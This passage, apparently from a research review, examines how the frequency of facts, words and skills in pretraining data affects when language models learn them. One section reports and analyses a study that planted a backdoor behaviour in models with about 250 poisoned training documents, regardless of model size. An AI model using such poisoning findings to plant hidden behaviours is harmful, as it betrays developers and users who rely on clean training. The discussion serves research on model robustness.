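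A model that fails to learn in any finite run might only need more time, so Gu and colleagues trained some models for much longer, with biographies making up 20% of the data. The smaller model read each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, but the accuracy of both stayed near zero. Yet in the planted-fact experiments described earlier, models recalled most facts after a few dozen to a few hundred exposures.

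They also measured how long the 70M model took to reach a given accuracy at different shares. If only the count mattered, halving the share would double the training time. This held for shares above 40%, but below that the time grew much faster. At a share of 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times as long as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares, and more than twice as long as predicted by an exponential curve. The model may still have been able to learn at low shares, but the delay grows so quickly that the training needed soon becomes impractical.

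The effect also occurs with skills. Gu and colleagues replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a mathematical corpus with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. Models trained on a mixture of this corpus and web text showed similar jumps in their ability to calculate slopes.

#### Competition for capacity

The 70M model probably had enough capacity to store the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates put the facts about 320,000 people at roughly 15 million bits, which a model of this size should be able to store. Gu and colleagues argue that using the capacity for other data reduced the model's loss more.

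They treat a well-trained model as an ideal learner with a limited capacity, which it fills with whatever lowers the average loss most. Suppose that a fraction f of all predictions depend on one fact. Storing one bit about the fact then lowers the average loss by f bits. The same bit of capacity could instead improve predictions of web text. If the excess loss on web text is A × M^(−b) for a model of capacity M, one more bit lowers it by A × b × M^(−(b+1)). Ignoring the exact proportions of the mixture, the fact is worth storing only if

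f > A × b × M^(−(b+1))

As a model grows, it runs out of very useful things to learn about web text, and rarer facts become worth storing.

The change is so abrupt because every person appears equally often in the main experiments, so all the biographies cross the threshold together. Natural facts have very different frequencies and would cross it a few at a time. Gu and colleagues accept that the jumps may be less visible in real data, but they still expect individual facts to have thresholds.

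To test the formula, they made biographies 1% of the data, varied how often different people appeared, and found the lowest frequency at which accuracy reached 80%. This threshold fell as model size to the power −1.15, so doubling a model's size lets it learn facts that are about 2.2 times rarer. The theory predicts an exponent of −1.28, based on b = 0.283 from their fit to the loss on web text. Three families of released models showed a similar pattern, with Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency, although the slope varied between families.

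The critical mixture share therefore depends on how many facts have to fit into it. At a share too low for the 410M model to learn the facts about 1.28 million people, leaving out three quarters of the people raised its accuracy on the full set to 23.5%, which means it had learned about 94% of the facts that remained. Keeping 56% of the people raised accuracy to about 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it almost at zero. Adding short summaries of the same facts also helped, because each fact then appeared more often in the same number of tokens.

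*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) applies this idea to models trained on a fixed mixture of mathematics and general knowledge, explaining their losses by how they divide capacity between the two. The theory describes the best possible model of a given capacity, but it leaves out the optimizer, the order of the data and the time needed to find that model.

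### Comparing countries

The country-comparison experiment by Chan and colleagues looks like another case of a critical share. When comparisons made up only 0.01% of the data, their 163-million-parameter models never learned the correct method, which is to compare the true areas.

However, these results also fit a rule based only on the count. Each step covered about 262,000 tokens. At a share of 0.1%, the model had read about 650,000 tokens of comparisons when the method appeared, at about step 2,500. The model at 0.01% had read only about 200,000 by the end of its run, at step 7,560. If learning takes 650,000 tokens of comparisons whatever the share, that model would have needed about 25,000 steps.

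Before the models found the correct method, they first chose the country they had seen mentioned more often. This tendency peaked at about step 200 and had mostly faded by step 1,000, whatever the share of comparisons. Models with few or no comparisons then settled into choosing a country by its position in the question. This phase was shorter when the share of comparisons was 0.1%, and models skipped it when the share was 1%. The final method was more than memorized answers, because a model trained without a fifth of the country pairs also learned to compare the countries in those pairs by their true areas.

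Chan and colleagues also changed how often different countries appeared while keeping the share of comparisons at 0.1%. When all countries appeared about equally often in both the ordinary text and the comparisons, the correct method emerged earliest and had the strongest influence on the answers. Its influence was weakest when both followed the uneven distribution found in natural text. So a model can learn a skill at different speeds from the same overall share of data, depending on how evenly the data covers the things the skill applies to. However, selecting text that mentions every country equally often also changes what the text is about, so evenness wasn't the only difference between the datasets.

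Some of the same phases appear in the OLMo-2 models, which trained on natural text without added comparisons. All four models first favoured the more frequently mentioned country, then relied on position. The 32B model began using the true areas after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13B model after about a trillion. The 1B and 7B models never did, even after training on about four trillion tokens each.

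The 32B model didn't always reach the final phase on the nine comparison tasks, which include comparing people's birth years and universities' endowments. But at its first checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the strongest influence on its answers in 15 of the 18 task versions. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value, where choosing the better-known name is usually wrong.

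The country results fit the capacity argument better than a rule based on count or share alone. The models were trained on natural text with similar proportions of relevant material, and the two smaller ones saw about ten times as much of it as the 32B model needed. Either rule would therefore have to allow for model size.

### Constant counts and relative frequencies

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that the count matters. The researchers planted an unwanted behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters by adding documents to their training data. Every model acquired the behaviour with 250 of these documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. The behaviour also appeared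 after about the same fraction of training in each model, and so after a similar number of the added documents.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found that dilution does matter. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Into both training sets they inserted the same texts, including book passages, biographies and test questions, each repeated up to 256 times, with the number chosen at random. For the same number of copies, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens had memorized less on nearly every test than the one trained on 100 billion. This extends an earlier result for benchmark questions in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), which warns that models may forget such questions at a different rate from random strings.

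Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. In their comparison, texts with equal counts were memorized less well in the larger corpus, so the count alone doesn't determine memorization. But if only relative frequency mattered, a text with 80 copies in 500 billion tokens would be remembered as well as one with 16 copies in 100 billion. The comparison doesn't establish this, because memorization at equal counts would also be weaker if a text in the larger corpus needed only two or three times as many copies, rather than five, to be remembered equally well.

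They also kept both the count and the share fixed and changed only the timing. In 1B models trained on 100 billion tokens, the final model had no memory of texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. When the same texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread throughout. The forgetting is consistent with Chang and colleagues' estimate that a model of this size would lose verbatim knowledge after 40 to 60 billion tokens, since the model here read 75 billion after the last insertion.

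Spacing matters even when the amount of repetition is the same. *FOREVER* (2026) studied models that learn a series of tasks while reviewing old material. Reviews at gradually lengthening intervals worked better than reviews at even or shrinking intervals, probably because forgetting is fastest at the start.

### Why the two findings can both hold

The 250-document result may owe something to model size, because Souly and colleagues generally gave larger models more data. In their main experiments, the number of training tokens was about 20 times the number of parameters. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the threshold frequency fell as model size to the power −1.15. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to size, the number of exposures at the threshold changes only as size to the power −0.15:

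threshold count = threshold frequency × tokens ∝ M^(−1.15) × M = M^(−0.15)

By this formula, the 13B model would need about 37% fewer documents than the 600M model, even though it is trained on 22 times as much text. Souly and colleagues tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so they could easily have missed a difference of this size. *Hubble* keeps the model the same size while the data grow fivefold, so the formula predicts that the required count also grows fivefold.

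Souly and colleagues also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double the usual amount of data. In the 600M model, 100 poisoned documents failed to install a backdoor when mixed into 6 billion tokens, or one per 60 million tokens. But 250 succeeded in 24 billion tokens, or one per 96 million. The share was lower in the run that succeeded, so share alone doesn't determine the outcome, even in models of the same size.

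Forgetting could reconcile this with *Hubble*. If memories in a small model last for about 40 billion tokens, the earlier calculation implies that spreading documents over 24 billion tokens instead of 6 billion reduces their effect by a factor of about two, not four. The 250 documents would then have the same effect as about 130 in the shorter run, which is still more than the 100 that failed. In *Hubble*, both training sets are at least about as long as the estimated lifetime of a memory, so dilution should reduce the effect by close to the full factor of five. This explanation is speculative, because it applies forgetting rates measured for facts in one family of models to a planted behaviour in another.

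The two studies also measure different things. All the models given 250 documents ended far above Souly and colleagues' threshold for success, so they would still have passed if the effect had been moderately weaker. Wei and colleagues' measures, such as the model's loss on an inserted passage, can reveal smaller changes. Souly and colleagues also planted a single association that every document reinforces, while the *Hubble* texts contain thousands of separate details. A single association probably takes up little capacity, which would make it worth learning at a lower frequency.

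Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied another kind of outcome, overall damage to a model. They corrupted part of the training data and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew as a power of the corrupted share, with an exponent that depended on model size and training time. They compared clean and corrupted runs after the same number of training tokens, so a larger share also meant a larger count, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. But the damage plausibly depends on the share, because a model trained for long enough on a mixture fits its proportions.

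A larger corpus may also reduce memorization by helping the model learn general patterns, so that it relies less on storing individual examples. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that larger training sets improve learning and reduce memorization, even when individual strings appear more often. This could explain some of the dilution seen with ordinary prose, but it is unlikely to explain dilution of arbitrary details such as a fictional person's birthday, which other text would not help a model predict.

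## Word frequency and the order in which models learn words

In experiments with planted facts, researchers set the frequencies, but only for material they add to the training data. They can run a similar test on ordinary text using words. A program can count how often each word occurs in the training data, and the word's surprisal at each checkpoint shows how well the model predicts it.

### 611 words in four models

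Chang and Bergen made the first systematic measurement of this kind. They trained four models with 37 million to 109 million parameters on about 850 million tokens from books and Wikipedia. Two were transformers (GPT-2 and BERT) and two were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. GPT-2 and one LSTM predicted each word from the text before it, while BERT and the other LSTM also used the text after it.

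Chang and Bergen took the 611 words from a checklist on which parents mark the words their child says, which let them compare models with children. They averaged each word's surprisal over up to 512 passages kept out of training, and counted the word as learned when this average fell to halfway between the level of a random guess and the model's lowest.

Frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned the words, with both on logarithmic scales. The first words the models learned, such as "the", "and" and "of", were all among the most frequent 3%. The last, such as "giraffe", "popsicle" and "zebra", were all among the rarest 15%. Adding four other properties of words raised the explained share only to between 92% and 95%. With the other properties held constant, the effects were:

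| Property of the word | Language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier | Earlier |
| Appears in longer sentences | Later, except in the LSTM that used only earlier text | Later |
| Has more letters | Earlier | Later |
| Has a more concrete meaning | No clear effect | Earlier |
| Word class | Nouns and function words after verbs and adjectives, but only in the two models that used only earlier text | Nouns first, function words (such as "if" and "the") last |

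The effect of word length is odd, because the models had no information about spelling. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words tend to have more meanings, which would make them slower to learn.

A fit this close means frequency predicts the order very well. It doesn't test the tenfold rule, because the points can lie close to a line of any slope.

### Children and word frequency

Word frequency alone explained about 1% of the variation in when children learn words. Their first words include "daddy", "ball" and "woof", and they learn "if" late, although it is one of the more common words in speech to children.

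The 1% figure understates the role of frequency because children hear function words constantly but learn them late, which hides the effect of frequency among other words. In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) also found that frequency explained almost nothing by itself, but adding it to the other four properties raised the explained share from 36% to 42%. For *Consistency and Variability in Children’s Word Learning Across Languages*, Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (2019) analysed reports on more than 32,000 children learning ten languages. Once they controlled for word class and other properties, frequency was the strongest overall predictor, with a clear effect among both nouns and verbs.

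Children also need to work out what a word means, so hearing it often helps less if its meaning is hard to infer. In *It's All in the Interaction*, Coffey, Zeitlin and colleagues (2024) studied 1,461 children and found that a word's frequency and how easy it is to picture strengthened each other's effects.

Another difference is how much each exposure contributes. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* describes the chance P that a child says a given word at age t by

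P / (1 − P) = C × t^κ

where C depends on the child and the word. If every exposure counted equally throughout childhood, κ would be 1. Estimates from five groups of children, 1,841 in all, ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ = 11.5, a child who is 10% older has about three times the odds of saying the word. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times. No fixed number of exposures could therefore serve as a threshold for children.

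For language models, the same formula can describe the fraction of the total fall in a word's surprisal that has occurred so far. In GPT-2 models trained on 24 million words of speech to and by children, the median κ was 1.16. Values were similar in Chang and Bergen's models, so the difference from children isn't specific to one architecture or type of text.

A κ this low means models learn words gradually. By the formula, the data must grow about 44-fold for a word to go from 10% to 90% of its final improvement. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that words may be quanta in the sense of the quantization model, since a model should learn a quantum suddenly. However, each curve is an average over about 50 passages, which could hide sudden improvements in particular contexts.

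The order in which models learn words also seems to reveal little about children's word learning that frequency doesn't. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) used frequency, concreteness and word class to predict when children learn words. Adding the models' learning order did not improve the predictions.

### Learning how common a word is

The main objection to Chang and Bergen's result is that a model can lower a word's surprisal without learning when to use the word. A model that can't yet use context does best by giving each word a probability equal to its overall share of the text. Early in training, the predictions of all four of Chang and Bergen's models moved towards these overall frequencies whatever the context, and later moved away again.

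The word "for" shows how this affects the measurement. In one of the LSTMs, its surprisal was 14.9 bits for a random guess and 4.4 at the model's best, so the halfway cutoff was about 9.7. If "for" makes up 1% of the text, a model that gives it a probability of 1% everywhere has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, well below the cutoff, although it has not learned where "for" belongs. With the same cutoff, any word that makes up more than about one in 800 words would count as learned once the model matched its overall frequency.

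A rare word such as "lollipop" appears less often than random guessing would predict. Its surprisal therefore rises when the model learns its overall frequency, and the model has to use context before the word can count as learned.

So common words would come first on this measure even if the model learned the overall frequency of every word at the same speed. Learning these frequencies lowers the loss, but it is closer to learning one table of numbers than to learning 611 separate skills. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the measure.

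Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, tested a technique that could help separate the two kinds of learning. The last layer of a language model can add a fixed number, called a bias, to each word's score before turning the scores into probabilities. If this number is the logarithm of the word's frequency, then

probability of a word ∝ frequency × e^(score from context)

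The model therefore starts training with the overall word frequencies, so the rest of the network can mainly learn the effects of context. This sped up early progress in translation models on five of six datasets.

Standard models hardly changed their biases during training, so they must have stored the word frequencies elsewhere. Meister and colleagues also took a trained model whose bias had been set from the word frequencies at the start, and removed the bias. Without it, the model no longer favoured common words and, if anything, favoured rare ones. They did not measure when the models learned individual words. Measuring this in models that start with the word frequencies would test the effect of frequency more cleanly, because a word's surprisal could fall below its starting level mainly through the use of context.

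### Nine measures of word learning

Ficarra and colleagues compared nine ways to measure whether a model knows a word. They varied the contexts, using places where the word comes next, places where a different word comes next, or both. They also varied what they measured in those contexts:

- the word's surprisal, averaged over contexts from real text;
- the same surprisal, with the contexts weighted by the model's own probabilities;
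- the difference between the model's log-probability for the word and that of Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model.

They trained GPT-2 models on three datasets and dated each word to the point after which its score stayed within a narrow range. This partly answers the objection, because a word's surprisal has not settled if the model has learned only its overall frequency and will later improve by using context. For the largest dataset, about 600 million words, frequency alone explained these shares of the variation across up to 262 words:

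| Contexts | Surprisal in real text | Weighted by the model | Difference from Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word comes next | 61% | 40% | 57% |
| A different word comes next | 6% | 23% | 1% |
| Both | 54% | 5% | 29% |

Frequency was the best single predictor on most measures, but three of the nine were almost unrelated to it. Chang and Bergen's measure, a word's surprisal when it is the next word, gave 61% here instead of more than 90%. The stricter definition may explain some of this drop. The models also trained on less text, and Ficarra and colleagues found that learning times were more predictable with larger datasets.

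The results for contexts where a different word comes next are harder to interpret. On the surprisal measure, the words that Ficarra and colleagues inspected all settled late and at about the same time, which left little variation to explain. On the comparison with Llama, the dates varied more and every word settled, but the five properties together explained only 3% of the variation. Frequency may have little to do with when a model learns where a word doesn't belong. The dates may also be noisy, because each estimate used only 100 such contexts.

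None of the nine measures gave an order close to the one in which children learn words. The strongest correlation was about 0.3, even though one of the datasets consisted of speech to children.

### Individual words in context

Averaging a word's surprisal over many passages hides differences between the passages. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, instead followed one million tokens, each in its own passage. They trained GPT-2 five times on the same 5.1 billion tokens, each time with different starting parameters and a different data order. They again counted a token as learned at the halfway point, but used a more flexible curve that could rise as well as fall.

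Besides frequency, they estimated how likely each token was given the four tokens before it, by counting such sequences in the training data. The table shows how much of the variation each explained.

| What varied between tokens | Frequency | Added by the four preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| When the model learned it | 76% | 0.1 points |
| Final surprisal | 27% | 33 points |
| Forgetting during training | 8% | 15 points |
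| Differences between the five runs | 20% | 4 points |

Frequency is still a strong predictor of when a model learns an individual token. Chang, Tu and Bergen also tested contextual diversity, the number of different tokens that appear near a given token, adjusted for frequency. Models learned tokens with more diverse contexts slightly later, but including contextual diversity barely improved the predictions.

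The first two rows of the table support the objection. The four preceding tokens strongly affect how well the model eventually predicts a token, but have almost no effect on when that token counts as learned. If the halfway point marked when the model learned to use context, more predictable tokens would probably reach it earlier. It may instead mostly reflect how the model learns overall frequencies.

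There is also direct evidence that the measure can go wrong. Chang, Tu and Bergen looked at 122 tokens that were among the least predictable from the preceding four tokens and also among the earliest to count as learned. For 89% of them, surprisal reached its lowest point within the first 1,000 steps and later rose substantially. For 96%, it never fell more than 5% below the level of a random guess. These tokens had early dates because the model never learned them well. They are a tiny fraction of the million, so they don't show how much this problem contributes to the 76%.

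The models were less likely to forget frequent tokens, where forgetting means that a token's surprisal rose again after falling. But the table shows that frequency explains forgetting much less well than it explains when a token is learned. Surprisal also rose and fell at similar times in all five runs, even though each run used a different data order, so the particular examples a model had just read can't explain the changes. Chang, Tu and Bergen argue that some learning becomes possible only once a model has acquired other abilities, which would limit how well frequency alone could predict the order of learning.

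### From single words to longer sequences

After learning how often each word occurs, models learn which words tend to follow which. Chang and Bergen found that their models' predictions came to resemble predictions based on word pairs before becoming more sophisticated. This happened even in the transformers, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring words.

Text written by models shows the same progression. In the later study by Chang, Tu and Bergen, 99.8% of the output was "the", commas and full stops after 100 training steps. After 1,000 steps, 87% of the models' continuations of a passage contained "of the first". By 10,000 steps, the models could generally finish a sentence coherently. Their predictions were most similar to overall word frequencies at about step 1,000, and then to the statistics of two-, three-, four- and five-word sequences, in that order.

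In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested how general this order is, using more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers as well as Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that carry information forward from word to word instead of using attention. The researchers measured how closely each checkpoint's predictions matched the statistics of sequences of one to five words, using sentences that were not in the training data.

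The order was the same across architectures, datasets and sizes. At the peak of the single-word stage, word frequency, five-word statistics and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. Larger models later relied less on overall word frequencies than smaller models did.

The timing was much less consistent. Larger models generally reached each stage earlier in the Pythia family, but the larger of two GPT-2 models generally reached them later. Models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, generally reached the stages in fewer steps than Pythia, and each step covered only about a quarter as many tokens, so they needed less than a quarter as much text. The two groups differed in both training data and batch size, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause. But it does show that the number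 of tokens read doesn't by itself determine when a model reaches each stage.

This progression runs partly from frequent patterns to rare ones, because a sequence can't be more common than the words it contains. Longer sequences are also harder to learn, since the model has to combine information from more words and needs more data to estimate what follows them. The fixed order therefore doesn't separate the effects of frequency and difficulty.

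### Why words are an easy case

Words are unusually well suited to testing whether frequency predicts learning. A word that is a single token can be counted exactly, whereas paraphrase and ambiguous names make facts harder to count. The count still combines a word's different meanings, such as "orange" the fruit and "orange" the colour.

The test also closely matches the training. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and the studies measure how well it does this. Every occurrence of "giraffe" in the training data is therefore practice for the test on "giraffe". The match is looser for facts, because a fact may appear in one form in the training data and in another in the test.

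Word frequencies also span a wide range. If "the" makes up about 5% of English text, it is at least 1,500 times as common as "lollipop" in Chang and Bergen's data. Over such a range, frequency can explain most of the variation in when a model learns words, even if it poorly predicts which of two similarly common words the model learns first.

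## Fact frequency and recall in models with public training data

Researchers can count how often a fact appears in a model's training data only if they have access to that data, so most of the evidence comes from a few model families whose developers published it, such as BLOOM, Pythia and OLMo. The first large studies tested whether finished models could recall facts. Later studies tested checkpoints saved during training, which can also show when a model learned a fact.

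### What finished models know

Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. Accuracy rose with this count in every model they tested. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Larger models also did better on questions with similar document counts. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the one with 560 million parameters.

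This rise is much more gradual than for planted biographies, where recall went from 20% to 80% over a tenfold range. The difference is probably partly due to noisy counts and to real questions varying in difficulty. If each question had a sharp threshold but the thresholds varied widely, the average would rise just as gradually, so the curve doesn't show that models learn individual facts gradually.

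To test whether the documents cause the knowledge, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web corpus C4. They grouped questions into tenfold ranges by number of relevant documents and picked 100 from each range. They deleted all the documents relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was clearly worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions with few, because the first model had mostly failed on those.

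This is good evidence of a causal effect, but it compares many documents with none, so it doesn't show how accuracy depends on the number of documents. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, though these differences are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

#### How large a model would rare facts need?

On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and concluded that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, almost six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to match the accuracy of humans or of a system trained for question answering. The estimate is very uncertain because the BLOOM models used to fit the trend differed in size by a factor of only about 300. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ parameters as an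 example.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar trend over a wider range. He tested 93 models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The logarithm of model size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size, within measurement error, although their reasoning had improved. Li also uses the trend to estimate models' undisclosed sizes from their accuracy, with a 90% prediction interval of about a factor of three in either direction.

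Li assumes that each model memorizes the facts above some cutoff frequency, and that larger models have lower cutoffs. The test is weak evidence for that assumption, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Dropping them makes the remaining questions fit a single order of difficulty better than the full set would.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Pythia models were more likely to give the true capital if the country was common in their training data. As the models got larger, they began to give the true capital instead of the false one, first for the most common countries and later for rarer ones.

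*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models and confirmed most of the findings, but the effect of frequency disappeared in the Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Perhaps models of this size have learned even the rarest capitals well. The measure is also sensitive to wording, since rephrasing the question could change how often a model relied on its memory by up to 80 percentage points.

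None of these results shows when a model learned a fact. A large model that knows a rare fact may have learned it early or just before training ended.

### Recall at successive checkpoints

If recall depends only on the number of exposures, a model should recall a fact seen 100 times by an early checkpoint as well as one seen 100 times by the end of training. Christoph and colleagues could check this because they counted exposures up to each of 42 checkpoints. Among the rarer facts, recall at a given count rose early in training and then changed little. This fits the prediction except in the early period, when each exposure seems to improve recall less. The run covered only about five billion tokens, too few to reveal the slow forgetting that may matter in larger runs.

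They modelled the chance of a correct answer after x exposures as

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^a

where a ranged from 0.084 to 0.120 across their eight models. For the best model, this gives 12% with no exposures, 34% after 10, 49% after 100 and 62% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase removes about a quarter of the remaining errors. The formula is too pessimistic about very common facts, because the same model got 85% of the facts with at least 1,024 exposures right.

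#### Facts in twelve languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, at checkpoints up to 1.7 trillion tokens. Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and hardly rose after that.

Frequency predicted recall only weakly after 20 and 41 billion tokens. By 125 billion tokens, still early in training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and its probability of recall was 0.95, and it was 0.93 at the end. But these correlations describe the share of facts recalled at each level of frequency, which is much easier to predict than whether the model knows a particular fact.

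Liu and colleagues also tried to predict individual facts. For each language, they chose the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't:

| Language | Best cutoff, in documents | Facts classified correctly | Facts recalled despite a count below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| French | 19 | 64% | 134 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
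| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Greek | 483 | 84% | 190 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

In English, predicting recall from fact counts was 82% accurate, but always predicting success would have done almost as well, because the model recalled about 80% of the facts. In Russian, Greek and Arabic, nearly all the prediction errors were facts that the model recalled despite a low count.

The cutoffs are also poor estimates of how many exposures each language requires. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, for example, so their count combines both languages.

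#### Learning and forgetting

Gottesman and colleagues used their more accurate entity counts to track a 1-billion-parameter model during training. Every 20,000 steps, they checked which facts the model had learned or forgotten, and how often each had appeared since the last check. The model generally learned more of the frequent facts than the rare ones. But it also forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times, and learned 8% of those that had appeared one to ten times.

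Some of this turnover may be noise, because a small change in the model can change a borderline answer from right to wrong. Still, the timing differed between kinds of fact. The model learned the most facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and the most about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000.

The form of the mentions may explain some of the remaining variation. Among facts that appeared more than ten times, mentions behind correct answers were slightly more likely than those behind wrong answers to name both the subject and the answer, instead of using phrases such as "the 47th president". The difference was largest for the most frequent facts. Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing indirect mentions with names in the training data to test whether explicit naming improves recall.

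The two studies of Wikipedia-trained models seem to disagree about the effect of model size. In Gottesman and colleagues' study, larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but hardly any better on rarer ones. In Christoph and colleagues' study, size helped mainly with the rarer facts. This may be because Christoph and colleagues let the models choose from a list of answers, which is easier than producing one, so improvements could appear at lower frequencies and level off sooner. If so, size helps most with facts that a model is close to learning.

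### Rare facts recalled through English

Liu and colleagues argue that the model learned many of the rare non-English facts from English text, which is possible even if transfer between languages is weak. At the 0.9% rate that Gaber and colleagues estimated for planted facts in English and Arabic, 100,000 English documents would help a model answer a question in Arabic roughly as much as 900 Arabic documents would.

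Liu and colleagues looked for transfer inside OLMo by comparing the model's internal representation of each question with that of its English translation. The two were more similar for rare facts that the model recalled than for rare facts that it didn't, but a clear gap appeared only after about 50,000 steps. The model already recalled more than 60% of the surprising facts in Arabic, Greek and Korean by step 20,000, so the extra similarity may result from successful recall rather than cause it.

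Guessing could also explain the surprising successes, many of which involved relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions. A model that recognizes a name as Korean can guess the continent without having learned anything else about the place. Transfer probably accounts for some of these cases, but Liu and colleagues did not change the training data to find out how many.

### A threshold for linear representations

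Frequency also predicts how a model represents facts internally. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. To complete "The capital of France is", it converts the vector for "France" into one from which it can predict "Paris". This normally takes many nonlinear steps, but for some relations a linear formula gives nearly the same result:

o = Ws + b

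Here s is the vector for the subject and o is the vector for the answer. The same W and b have to work for every country.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues fitted such a formula to each of about two dozen relations, using eight examples per relation. They tested each formula by using it to edit the model's representations. For example, they might change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model predicts he played the guitar instead of the trumpet. A formula's causality score is the share of these edits that succeed.

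The researchers counted how often the subjects and answers had appeared together by each of eight OLMo checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The average count for a relation correlated at 0.82 with its causality score, compared with 0.66 for the subject's count alone and 0.59 for the answer's. Average causality scores passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. For GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters that they tested only after training, the threshold was about 2,000.

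The thresholds in the OLMo models didn't depend on the stage of training, which suggests a simple way to calculate when a relation will reach its threshold. Suppose that the pairs in one relation appear together 10,000 times on average over 2 trillion tokens, at an even rate. They would reach a threshold of 1,000 after 200 billion tokens. If the pairs in another relation appear together only 2,000 times, they would reach it after a trillion.

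However, these are averages over whole relations, and a model can evidently recall facts well before it crosses the threshold for representing them in this orderly way. OLMo-7B correctly named the constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples in the prompt, although its causality score for that relation was only 44%. The stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data.

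#### Estimating frequency from the model

Frequency can also be estimated from the model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues trained a regression on measurements from OLMo-7B to predict how often an answer, such as "The Beatles", appeared in the training data. Its predictions were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time for relations the regression had not been trained on. A regression that used only the model's accuracy and the probability it gave the right answer did little better than guessing the average.

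The method also worked to some extent on a model with different training data. A regression fitted to OLMo and applied to GPT-J produced estimates within a factor of ten of the true value 65% of the time. A regression fitted to GPT-J and applied to OLMo did so 49% of the time, compared with 41% for guessing the average.

Individual estimates could be badly wrong. For "Princess Diana", the estimate was 4.6 times too low when the regression used Prince William as the subject, and 207 times too low when it used Prince Harry. Estimates of how often a subject and answer appear together, a closer measure of a fact's frequency, were barely more accurate than guessing the average.

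### When the date depends on the question

A model may recall a fact when tested in one format but not in another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested 230 facts at 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, using six formats that included sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true.

If all the formats draw on the same stored fact, a model that recalls it in one format should also recall it in any other format it can handle. Elhelo and colleagues checked this in 1,031 cases. In 47.9% of them, the model did not recall the fact in the second format by the expected checkpoint. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%. A delay of even one checkpoint counts as a failure, so these figures don't show how long the delays were.

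A model has seen a fact the same number of times whichever format researchers use to test it, so if the formats give different dates for when the model learned the fact, that number can't predict all of them. Facts learned in formats where the model has to produce the answer generally carried over to the other formats, but facts learned in the others carried over less reliably.

The missing ingredient may be practice at retrieving facts in a given form. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tests this with artificial facts. Models read 300 test facts only as statements and then had to produce the answers in a list. The experiment varied how many other facts the models read in forms that request an answer:

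| Share of facts written as requests | Test facts recalled in a list |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 12% |
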